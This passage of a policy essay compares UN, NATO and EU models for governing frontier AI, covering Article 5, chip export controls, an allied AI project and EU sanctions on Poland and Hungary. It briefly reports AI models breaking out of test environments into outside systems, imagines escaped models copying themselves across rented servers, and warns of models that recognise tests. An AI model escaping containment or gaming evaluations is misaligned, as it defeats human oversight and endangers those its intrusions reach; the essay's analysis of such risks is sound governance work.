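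Several dozen small states acting together would have a better chance. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed something similar in a message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. That would make AI policy more like the global minimum tax. But many of the countries at Bridgetown were asking for more AI, and refusing it would hurt them.

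Their demands matter for safety as well as fairness. A government that can't test a model has to trust the developer's account of it, and one with no incident team may not notice an intrusion. Training such teams would not prevent an escape, but it could help victims detect one. The victim raised the alarm at Hugging Face, and the next victim could be in any country. Poorer countries are also more likely to accept restrictions from a body that has helped them use AI than from one that only limits their use of it.

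### An empty chair and a shrinking budget

Guterres has done more than any government to advance this work, and he leaves office on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had not chosen a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal vote on 30 November with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight votes in favour, and one permanent member opposed her. Diplomats have begun to discuss a caretaker.

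It is not yet clear what the next Secretary-General will do about AI. Grynspan heads UNCTAD, the agency that counted the countries missing from AI discussions. Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA and knows the problems of inspection well, but three permanent members of the Security Council opposed him. The Ugandan diplomat Olara Otunnu promised to harness AI's opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in an age of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Neither promise amounts to a policy on frontier models. The winner will need the approval of the American government, which has rejected new global structures for AI, and so may be reluctant to begin by reviving a proposal for one.

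The UN is also short of money. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, which is about $3.45 billion for 2026, but the Trump administration has cut American funding. By the Panel's figures, five American technology companies were investing about $650 billion a year in early 2026, mostly in data centres. That equals the UN's regular budget roughly every two days.

A scientific panel and a yearly conference are cheap enough to survive budget cuts. An inspection agency would cost more but would probably still be affordable, since the IAEA spends only about €160 million a year on checking nuclear material around the world. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. The Panel notes that even the governments of most rich countries lack people who understand frontier AI, and the UN would have to compete for them with the companies it wanted to inspect.

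### The case against a UN agency for AI

Some critics think the UN should not create an AI agency even if it could afford one. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises quite different problems in weapons, surveillance and economic development, and that a single agency would handle all of them badly. Nuclear risks are also easier to define than AI risks. China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while experts still dispute whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

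Nabil points to the UN's trouble agreeing on autonomous weapons, a much narrower question. In 2023 a General Assembly committee voted on its first resolution on these weapons, which only stressed the need to address them. India, Russia and three other countries voted against it, and eight abstained, including China. If members divide over a mild statement on one use of AI, they are unlikely to agree on the powers of an agency that would govern all of AI.

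Nabil wants existing UN agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, develop voluntary standards and advise poorer countries that lack expertise. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, which he grants is an advantage over clubs such as the OECD. The UN's own advisory body on AI also declined to recommend a new agency in 2024, but said governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

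The institution proposed in the Stubb–Støre call avoids the first objection, because it would deal only with frontier models and have three defined tasks, whereas Nabil criticises a broad agency with no specific mandate. Dividing the work among existing agencies is also a poor way to handle loss of control, because containment can fail wherever nobody checks it. The agencies for telecommunications, education and human rights each deal with some effects of AI, but none has the job of checking whether a laboratory can contain its models.

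Scientific disagreement is a weaker objection than it was. Forty scientists and other experts, including some from China, Russia and the United States, have now broadly agreed that there are no reliable methods for controlling advanced AI, and several companies' models have since broken into outside systems. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but governments regulate many dangers whose probability they can't calculate.

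Nabil's point about rivalry between the great powers has held up best. A narrow mandate would not make the United States accept an institution it has rejected outright, or make China stop promoting open models. The other 190 or so members could set up the institution without them, agree on tests and share reports of incidents. They would understand the danger better, but would have no authority over most of the laboratories that might cause it.

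## NATO: mutual defence and alliances of like-minded states

Governments that can't win every power's agreement at the UN can still cooperate with countries they already trust. Twelve states in Europe and North America did so in 1949, when they founded NATO to defend one another against the Soviet Union. The alliance now has 32 members. Its treaty is about a thousand words long. The core is Article 5, a pledge of collective defence in which members agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

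### What Article 5 promises

After an armed attack on an ally in Europe or North America, every other ally must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". That may include armed force, but each government chooses its own contribution, so one could send a division of troops and another could send intelligence and field hospitals. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* explains that the vague wording was a compromise between the European founders, who wanted American forces to come to their aid automatically, and the United States, which refused to promise that.

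The allies make decisions in the North Atlantic Council, where each has an ambassador. The Council works by consensus, which can cause long delays. Sweden applied to join in May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but became a member only in March 2024 because Türkiye and Hungary delayed their approval.

NATO's integrated command makes its promise of mutual defence more believable. The command is a permanent military headquarters that plans the members' joint defence, and an American officer has always led it. Governments keep control of most of their forces in peacetime, but they commit units to common plans and train them to common standards. Multinational forces serve in eight countries on the alliance's eastern edge. An invader there would probably kill soldiers from several allies on the first day, which would make it hard for those allies' governments to stay out.

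All this raises the penalty an outsider can expect for attacking a member. NATO has much less power over the members themselves. The treaty has no procedure for expelling an ally or for fining one that breaks its commitments.

### The response to 11 September 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. On the evening of 12 September 2001, before anyone had proved who was responsible, the Council decided that the attack would fall under Article 5 "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad" (NATO, 2001). The United States had not asked for this, and Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway hesitated, according to *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency*.

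On 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation, the Council confirmed that Article 5 applied. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including sharing more intelligence, guarding American facilities and opening their airspace and ports. From 9 October seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies, and later that month NATO ships began watching for terrorists in the Mediterranean.

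NATO's members made their political promise within a day of 11 September 2001, but took three weeks to attribute the attacks. Their military help was modest. The United States began its war in Afghanistan on 7 October largely outside NATO's command, partly because American officers did not want to clear their plans with 18 other governments. NATO did not take over the international force there until August 2003.

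### Who pays for the common defence

Troops that deter an attack on Germany also protect Belgium, so Belgium is tempted to let Germany pay. Within the alliance, deterrence is a public good like Barrett's lighthouse. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed why the largest members then tend to pay more than their share.

In a simple version of their model, each ally values the alliance's total defence, Q, at v × ln(Q), where v measures how much the ally cares about defence and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit is worth roughly v/Q, so each unit adds less value than the one before. If every unit costs 1, an ally keeps buying until v/Q falls to 1.

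Suppose a large ally has a v of 10 and a small one has a v of 2. On their own, they would buy 10 and 2 units. Once allied, the large one still buys 10. The small one benefits from those 10 for free and buys none, because an eleventh would be worth only about 0.2 to it.

Together, the two allies value an extra unit at 12/Q, so the best total for the pair is 12 units. Moving from 10 units to 12 would cost 2 and be worth about 2.2 to the pair. But it would be worth only about 1.8 to the large ally and 0.4 to the small one, so neither will pay for it alone. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the large ally pays for all of it. If they split the cost of the last two units in proportion to how much each values defence, the large ally would pay about 1.7 and the small one about 0.3, and both would gain slightly.

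The figures for 1964 fitted the theory fairly well. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies, was an exception at 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that allies spend more when their forces also serve national aims.

Later research has given the theory less support. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-riding in alliances*, studied how the smaller allies responded to American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988. Most of them did free-ride, but the smallest did so no more than the middle-sized ones. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence before 2010 that rich allies were bearing poor allies' share of the defence burden.

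The United States still pays more than its share. It has 52% of the allies' combined GDP but accounts for about 60% of their defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. Among the Europeans, though, distance from Russia now seems to matter more than size. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, estimates this year's spending at 5.33% of GDP in Lithuania, 5.11% in Estonia and 4.92% in Latvia, three of the smallest allies. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for the possibility that a country on the enemy's border would value defence more than a distant one.

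### The spending targets of 2014 and 2025

NATO has tried to correct free-riding with defence spending targets, which carry no legal penalty. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the allies agreed to aim for 2% of GDP within a decade. Three allies met that level at the time, and only seven did eight years later, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the number rose, reaching 28 of the 31 allies with armed forces by 2025, on the revised figures that ICDS reports.

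At The Hague in June 2025, the allies raised their spending target to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending, such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Governments must now submit yearly plans, which the 2014 agreement did not require. Spain negotiated an exemption.

A published target and peer pressure therefore achieved little until the danger became obvious. That is discouraging for AI governance, because governments would need to pay for safeguards before a disaster.

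### Doubts about the United States

American pressure also helped to raise European spending. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large ally could not easily threaten to abandon the small ones, because carrying out the threat would hurt it too. President Trump has made the threat more believable. On the way to the Hague summit, he said there were "numerous definitions of Article Five" (*NATO allies call Russia ‘long‑term threat’, vow 5pc defence spending*). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, insisted that Trump was still totally committed to the article.

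The dispute over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, tested the alliance in a way its founders had not planned for. Denmark is itself a founding member. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover, but dropped the threat after talks with Rutte. He revived the claim to Greenland on the eve of July's summit in Ankara. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, replied that her country was ready to defend "every inch of NATO including our own territory", according to ABC News' *Danish PM says Greenland is 'not for sale'* (2026). Trump was also angry that some allies had refused to let American forces use their bases freely to attack Iran.

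The leaders then signed a declaration of their "ironclad commitment" to Article 5. On the flight home, Trump threatened to withdraw troops from Europe if there was no deal on Greenland (Hallas, *Trump threatens troop withdrawals if deal on Greenland isn't struck*, 2026). ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) notes that he also dodged a direct question about whether the United States would help allies under attack.

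If the United States seized Greenland, it could block any decision in the Council. Other allies could still help Denmark, because the duty to assist falls on each ally individually. But they would have to do so without the integrated command, which an American general leads.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who trust one another less have more reason to keep large forces of their own, so an alliance can become less friendly without becoming weaker. Its members do, however, coordinate less well. Europe seems to be moving towards larger forces of its own. Denmark is among the countries that will spend more than 3% of GDP on core defence this year, and ICDS expects that Europe and Canada together could outspend the United States by the end of the decade.

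### What NATO does about AI

NATO treats AI mainly as a tool for its armed forces to use. Its first AI strategy, in October 2021, set out six principles: AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and its users should try to reduce bias. Governability, the principle closest to the problem of loss of control, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

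The allies revised the strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI, which produces text and images. They also called for an alliance-wide network to test and evaluate military AI. Since then NATO has emphasised speed. In 2025 it bought Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield data. The procurement took only six months. At The Hague, the allies approved a plan to bring new technology into service within two years.

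The allies continued in this direction at the 2026 summit, where they endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to help them adopt technology faster, according to NATO (2026). *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) mentions AI only once, in a sentence about a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models", and contains nothing about keeping control of those models.

NATO is missing an opportunity to set rules for containing military AI. The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI both exclude military systems, so another body has to set those rules. NATO already writes common standards for ammunition and radios so that allies can use one another's equipment. It could do the same for isolating AI models during tests, and allies might refuse to connect to the systems of a member that ignored the standard. They could start from the principle of governability, which is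 currently soft law, with each government judging its own compliance.

### Could an escaped AI trigger Article 5?

The allies have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and since 2021 that a series of smaller ones could add up to an armed attack. They have set no threshold and would judge each case separately. They have never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. Albania considered doing so in 2022, after hackers linked to Iran disrupted its government's online services, but cut diplomatic ties with Iran instead.

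Article 5 can cover attacks by non-state groups, as the response to al-Qaeda showed. But al-Qaeda's leaders had decided to attack the United States, whereas an escaped AI system might do damage without any person or government having decided to attack. The treaty doesn't define an armed attack, so if a system shut down Poland's power grid and people died, the Council could probably agree to call it one. Poland would have to ask for help or consent to it. Article 5 would be harder to apply if the system escaped from a Polish laboratory and did damage only in Poland, since NATO treats purely domestic attacks as outside the article.

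What the allies would do after invoking Article 5 matters more than whether they could invoke it. In 2001 they could target training camps and the government in Afghanistan that sheltered the attackers. An escaped AI model, by contrast, might have copies running on rented computers in a dozen countries, several of them allies. The threat of retaliation that NATO uses to deter Russia would not deter the model. The useful responses would be to share intelligence, find the copies and get their hosts to shut them down, which would require help from countries outside the alliance, including China.

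Article 4 might serve better than Article 5 because it lets any ally call a meeting when it believes its security is under threat. The Council would not first have to decide whether software can commit an armed attack. Allies could then send technical help within days.

Blaming the wrong attacker is a greater danger than responding slowly. In July 2026 Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. If something similar had happened to a power grid near the Russian border, the North Atlantic Council might have spent those days discussing how to respond to Russia. The allies set a good precedent with their conditional decision of 12 September 2001, when they supported the United States at once but waited for evidence before naming the attacker.

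### A joint AI project for allies

NATO's methods are better suited to preventing an AI's escape than to responding to one. Some researchers and companies want like-minded countries to develop and guard advanced AI together and control who gets the chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2024 for an "entente" of democracies that would secure a lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that joined it.

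*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most detailed plan, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. They would pool money to build a huge computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models on it. People in member countries could use the models online, or licensed organisations could run copies.

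The partnership would start with a pilot and expand only if the pilot succeeded. Private developers could join later, and would have good reason to, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or perhaps only to it. Belfield compares this with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who got more technology and earlier deliveries if they paid more. Such a bargain reduces free-riding because the partnership could refuse non-contributors access to its models, whereas deterrence protects even allies that pay nothing towards it.

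Allies who shared a cluster would also have to share its security. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a hostile state takes level four or five. Under the plan, American security agencies would guard the site, and staff would face intrusive background checks and work in sealed rooms without their phones. Companies are unlikely to accept these measures voluntarily, since they would slow research and drive away recruits.

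The strongest argument for a single project is containment, because the chance that every developer contains its models falls quickly as the number of developers grows. However, the project's staff would have no rivals to point out their mistakes, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to spot them. The project would also be training the most capable models anywhere, so a failure could be worse than one at an ordinary company.

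Belfield scores the allied project against a purely American one and a private one. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other qualities, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but the low ranking for feasibility is hard to dispute. The project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build.

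### Chip export controls

The allies' main means of pressure would be their control over the supply of advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of these chips and the tools for making them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important tools, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. The restrictions were meant to hold back China's armed forces and its AI industry, and a country could not regain access to the chips by improving its safety rules.

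Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would change that. Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had certified as regulating frontier AI properly. A country that failed could fix its rules and apply again. The members would build up the system in stages:

1. Every advanced chip gets an identity number, and companies report each sale to a registry. Reports from six firms, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
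2. Auditors make random checks on suppliers and data centres. If a chip goes missing, the last registered holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could reveal its rough location by how long it takes to answer a signal, or stop working unless it regularly receives a new permit.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

Preventing loss of control requires enforcement like this, which acts before a dangerous training run. It would affect few people, since the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield also argues that countries can't stockpile advanced AI chips for long, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

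That last argument works better for commercial competition than for safety. A developer with old chips may fall behind its rivals but still be able to train a dangerous model, especially as better methods reduce the computation needed. Belfield accepts that the whole approach would be much weaker if such methods or training across many sites made big clusters less important. Controls also make smuggling profitable and give China a reason to develop its own chips.

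American policy has also been less steady than Belfield expected. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. A chip agreement requires its members to give up sales for the sake of safety. If the leading member sells exemptions, the Dutch and Japanese governments will struggle to explain to their companies why they should lose business.

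NATO has the wrong membership to govern advanced AI. The Netherlands and the United States belong to it, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do not. The United States began assembling a more suitable group in December 2025 with Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI whose first signatories included Britain, Japan and South Korea. The declaration covers supply and investment but does not make chip sales depend on safety rules.

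### Speed, trust and the risk of provoking China

One advantage of a small group is that its members can share secrets they would never give to a UN agency, such as how a model got out of its test environment. Several of them already exchange intelligence every day. They could also probably agree on a safety standard in months, and control of the chips would let them apply it to many countries that had no part in writing it.

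Trust between allies has limits, however. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the American bomb. Each country that joins a project brings more people who could leak its work.

China has already objected to technology blocs. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador complained of an "us-vs-them clique". Belfield replies that a chip agreement would be fairer than today's controls, because China could regain access by meeting the standards. It isn't clear how much that offer is worth, since the risk of espionage would keep the joint project closed to China. Even if China followed every rule, its rivals would build the most powerful models together without it.

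Belfield argues that a rival that expected to lose the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to stop the project through cyberattacks, a blockade or even military strikes. A blockade is an obvious possibility because Taiwan makes most of the chips the project would need. Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten China less than an American one, since a president could hardly prepare a surprise attack in secret with half a dozen allies involved. That is plausible for surprise attacks, but a joint project would do little to reassure a government that feared falling permanently behind.

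Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue in *Moving beyond competition* that treating AI as a zero-sum contest threatens stability. They recommend cooperating in specific fields where both sides benefit, such as healthcare, farming and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the most relevant of these to loss of control, and it may be a good place to start because an escaped model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones.

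Belfield expects that a clear lead in AI would let the allies take their time over safety. But China would have little reason to believe that a closed project was going slowly, and would probably race to catch up. The allies could help reassure China by sharing selected evidence, such as the timing of large training runs and the results of safety tests. Belfield suggests that the project could eventually accept inspections like those under the START treaties.

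### Relying on one member

The allies would also have to trust the United States. Under Belfield's plan, the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they would have no vote. If chips needed regular permits to keep working, whoever issued the permits could switch off an ally's data centres during an unrelated dispute. Denmark's partnership in the F-35 programme did not protect it from American demands for Greenland.

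The allies have some power. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and could use Canadian and French electricity. Belfield suggests that if the United States shut its allies out, they might threaten to start a rival project with those resources. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China, so the threat would not be very convincing.

Europe could still decide to build its own frontier AI for the same reason that it is rebuilding its armies, which is to depend less on the United States. In defence, Olson and Zeckhauser's paradox is that mistrust among allies can strengthen the alliance, because the forces they build for themselves add to its total strength. But each new frontier AI project would add another place from which a model could escape.

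## The European Union: laws that bind member states

Members of the European Union must obey the rulings of the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, even on laws they voted against. NATO has no such court in which Denmark could challenge an American claim to Greenland. Most EU governments usually comply, but Poland and Hungary resisted for years. Their cases are the best test of what supranational law can do when a government doesn't want to follow it.

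### How EU law reaches national courts

The EU's legal power rests largely on two disputes about small sums. In the first, a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, sued after the Netherlands raised its duty on a West German chemical from 3% to 8%. The 1957 Treaty of Rome barred members from increasing duties on one another's goods, but the Dutch government argued that the treaty was a matter between states. In 1963 the Court of Justice held that companies and citizens could rely on the treaty directly in their own national courts, a doctrine called direct effect.

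The other dispute began when an Italian lawyer, Flaminio Costa, refused to pay a 1,925-lire electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the power industry. Italy had passed the nationalisation law after joining the treaty, and Italian courts normally followed the newer law. In Costa v ENEL (1964) the Court of Justice held that European law takes priority over national law, whichever came first, a principle called primacy. The nationalisation survived, but primacy has applied ever since.

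These rulings made ordinary national judges the main enforcers of EU law. A judge who is unsure what that law requires can ask the Court of Justice and then apply its answer. A government can ignore a complaint from Brussels much more easily than a judgment from one of its own courts.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the laws. Ministers from the member states, meeting as the Council, usually pass them together with the directly elected European Parliament. In most fields the Council needs the votes of 55% of states (15 of the 27), representing 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least four states, so the three largest can't do it alone. Ministers usually look for a text that nearly everyone can accept, but they bargain differently when they know they can be outvoted.

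In September 2015 the Council voted to move up to 120,000 asylum seekers, mainly from Greece and Italy, to other members. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, but the decision applied to them too. Hungary and Slovakia challenged it at the EU's Court of Justice and lost. Hungary and Poland still took in nobody under the scheme. In April 2020, two and a half years after the scheme expired, the Court ruled that Hungary, Poland and Czechia had broken EU law.

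### From a warning letter to a daily fine

When the Commission thinks a country is breaking EU law, it first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the Commission isn't satisfied with the reply, it issues a "reasoned opinion", which sets out the breach and gives a deadline. After that it can take the country to the Court of Justice. Most cases end before they reach the Court, because the government changes its rules or persuades the Commission that nothing is wrong.

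A country that loses a case must comply, but the first ruling usually carries no penalty. If the country still does nothing, the Commission has to sue again, and the Court can then impose a lump sum, a daily fine or both. The Court imposed its first daily fine in 2000, ordering Greece to pay €20,000 a day over a toxic rubbish tip in Crete, eight years after the original ruling.

The Court can act much faster when waiting would cause irreversible damage. In July 2017 it ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest, one of Europe's last ancient forests, about a week after the Commission asked. Poland kept logging until November, when the Court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day. A body trying to halt a dangerous AI training run would need a similar emergency power, but it would have to secure compliance in far less than four months.

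### Euratom's inspectors

The EU's founders also created a supranational body to check a dangerous technology. On the day they signed the Treaty of Rome, the six countries also signed a treaty setting up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its inspectors, who now work for the Commission, can enter civil nuclear plants, examine records and question staff. If an operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can get an order from the president of the Court of Justice, or issue one itself in an emergency.

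The Euratom treaty also made the Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium for civil use, but companies keep the right to use them. This is a mild version of the international ownership that Baruch proposed in 1946. The Commission can punish a company without going through its government, by issuing a warning, withdrawing nuclear material, or putting the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside management on a German fuel plant at Lingen, which had sent uranium abroad without declaring it.

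Euratom's compulsory inspections cover civil nuclear plants in France, which has nuclear weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without them. But the Euratom treaty exempts material meant for defence, so Euratom could not inspect France's weapons programme. Outsiders also worried that Europeans were inspecting themselves. In 1973 the IAEA signed an agreement with Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons that allowed IAEA inspectors to work alongside Euratom's.

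An AI agency with similar powers could enter a laboratory, take away its access to computing power and put someone else in charge. These powers would be much more useful for preventing an escape than suing a government. The six founders accepted such powers when they had little nuclear industry to protect and hoped to build one together, whereas the United States and China would be giving up control of an AI industry that already exists.

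### Poland's judges

The Law and Justice party came to power in Poland in 2015 and began taking control of the courts. This threatened the EU's whole legal system, which depends on national judges who are free to rule against their own governments.

In 2018 a new Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have removed more than a third of them. The Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice, which ordered it in October to suspend the law. The judges returned to work, parliament reversed the change within weeks, and Poland paid no fine.

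Poland resisted much longer over a new chamber for disciplining judges. The Court ordered it to suspend the chamber's work in July 2021. In October Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the government had filled with allies, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. Three weeks later the Court of Justice imposed a fine of €1 million a day. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. By the time the fine ended in June 2023, it had cost Poland more than €500 million.

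Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022, though its replacement kept some of the same faults. The EU was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery grants and loans until Poland met conditions that included abolishing the chamber, and this probably mattered more than the fine.

A larger change came only after the opposition won the October 2023 election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, based on the new government's reform plans. Verfassungsblog's *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (2026) argues that the Commission moved too quickly and lost its leverage while opponents of the reforms could still veto them. President Andrzej Duda blocked several of them, and so has his successor, Karol Nawrocki.

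### Hungary's frozen funds

Hungary held out longer. Viktor Orbán governed from 2010 to 2026 with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution, and his party gained control of much of the media and the judiciary.

The EU's most serious political sanction is in Article 7 of its main treaty, which lets governments suspend a member's voting rights. Four fifths of the member states can declare that a country is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. To suspend its vote, all the others must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, so neither was in real danger of losing its vote. Poland's government later changed, but Slovakia's new prime minister, Robert Fico, was friendly to Hungary's prime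 minister, Viktor Orbán. Agence Europe's *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary* reports that the Parliament again voted in November 2025, by 415 to 193, that Hungary was seriously violating EU values, but the procedure still did not advance.

Court rulings were a slow remedy. Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, lost its frequency in February 2021. The Court of Justice ruled five years later, in February 2026, that this broke EU law, as Wahl recounts in *Hungary* (2026).

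The dispute over asylum has lasted even longer. The Commission sent its first letter in December 2015, and the Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020. Hungary kept most of its system, and in June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day. Orbán refused to pay, and the Commission again deducted the money. At that rate, the total comes to about €1.1 billion by early December 2026.

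Withholding funds put far more at stake. A regulation in force since 2021 allows the Council to suspend payments when weak courts or corruption put the EU's money at risk. Suspension takes a qualified majority, so one friendly government can't block it. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary. Other rules held up the recovery money and further regional funds. CEPS's *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026) puts the total withheld since 2022 at roughly €18 billion.

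Orbán's government responded by giving more power to an independent council of judges in 2023. That December the Commission released €10.2 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023), the day before EU leaders were to decide on opening membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks, but he left the room and let the decision pass. The Commission said Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts, but many members of the European Parliament suspected it had released the money in exchange for Orbán dropping his veto, and the Parliament sued the Commission.

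On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. In May the new government agreed a deal with the Commission that could free €16.4 billion in return for reforms, according to Gaal's *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban* (2026). It joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which the previous prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had refused to join. The government says it also amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, as reported in Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). On 13 October the Council released €4.2 billion, about two-thirds of the money it had suspended in 2022. Hungary had permanently lost the rest because it missed the deadlines for using it.

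### What changed the governments' behaviour

The size of the penalty seems to explain part of this record. A fine of €1 million a day costs Hungary less than 0.2% of its GDP each year, while the €18 billion was worth nearly 9% of a year's GDP. Under the compliance condition, a government that gains votes from its asylum policy can afford the fine much more easily than the loss of the funds.

Even so, freezing €18 billion did not make Orbán give up control of the courts and the media, because his power depended on it. Elections brought the big changes in both countries. The frozen money gave the opposition a good argument, and Magyar made recovering it a priority. He told reporters that the real reason for the freeze was corruption (Newsday, 2026). But Hungarians were also angry about high prices and domestic scandals, so nobody can say how many votes the EU's pressure changed.

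The asylum fine is an exception, because a change of government has not ended it. Magyar's ministers wanted to settle the matter by the end of the year, according to Sereg's *Miért fizet az állam napi egymillió eurós bírságot?* (2026). They were still only hopeful of a deal on 2 December, according to the headline of Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). Magyar also favours a strict migration policy, and even a government eager to please Brussels will put up with a moderate fine for a policy its voters like.

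The Article 7 procedure also outlasted Orbán's government. Daily News Hungary reported that Magyar hoped it would close by October or November. But Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that in early December Socialist members of the European Parliament were demanding further reforms, and that the issue had become tied to bargaining over the Parliament's top posts.

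An AI agreement between great powers would lack two features of these cases. Poland and Hungary receive far more from the EU budget than they pay in, so the EU could withhold money from them. The EU has also been gentler with its largest members. When France and Germany broke its limit on budget deficits in 2003, the other finance ministers voted to put the penalty procedure on hold.

Poland and Hungary also broke the rules openly, through published laws. The EU has been much worse at catching hidden violations. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. National authorities in Europe had approved the cars, and American researchers and regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. AI models that recognise tests pose the same problem, so even a law with heavy fines would depend on inspectors who can't be fooled.

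### Where one government can still block the rest

The EU's members gave up their vetoes mainly over trade, the environment and the single market. They must still agree unanimously on most foreign policy and defence decisions, on tax, and on admitting new members. National security remains each government's responsibility.

Under Orbán, Hungary blocked €6.6 billion in military support for Ukraine for two years (Kyiv Post). In early 2026 it also held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months. It could do this because the loan required a change to the EU's budget rules, which needs unanimity (Liboreiro, 2026). Orbán's stated reason was that Russian oil had stopped flowing through a pipeline across Ukraine. Hungary and Slovakia delayed a package of sanctions on Russia over the same dispute (Belga, *EU formally approves €90bn Ukraine loan and 20th Russia sanctions package*).

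The other governments have found some ways around the veto. Sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all 27 members renew them, which gave Orbán a regular chance to threaten the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves. In December 2025 the Council froze the reserves indefinitely by qualified majority, using an emergency clause in the economic part of the treaties.

When EU law already covers a subject, it can also bind how member states vote on it in international bodies. Wahl reports that the Court of Justice ruled in January 2026 that Hungary had broken the law by voting against the EU's agreed position on cannabis in a UN commission. Because the EU now has an AI Act, its members might also have to vote together in UN talks on the civilian AI that the Act covers. This would not apply to military AI, and any member could still veto a common foreign policy on it.

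### The dispute over democratic legitimacy

Sceptics object that voters never clearly agreed to any of this. The Treaty of Rome didn't mention primacy, which judges established in a case about an electricity bill. Citizens don't elect the Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws. They do elect the European Parliament, but only about 51% voted in 2024, and many used the election to judge their national governments. After French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which France and the Netherlands ratified without another referendum.

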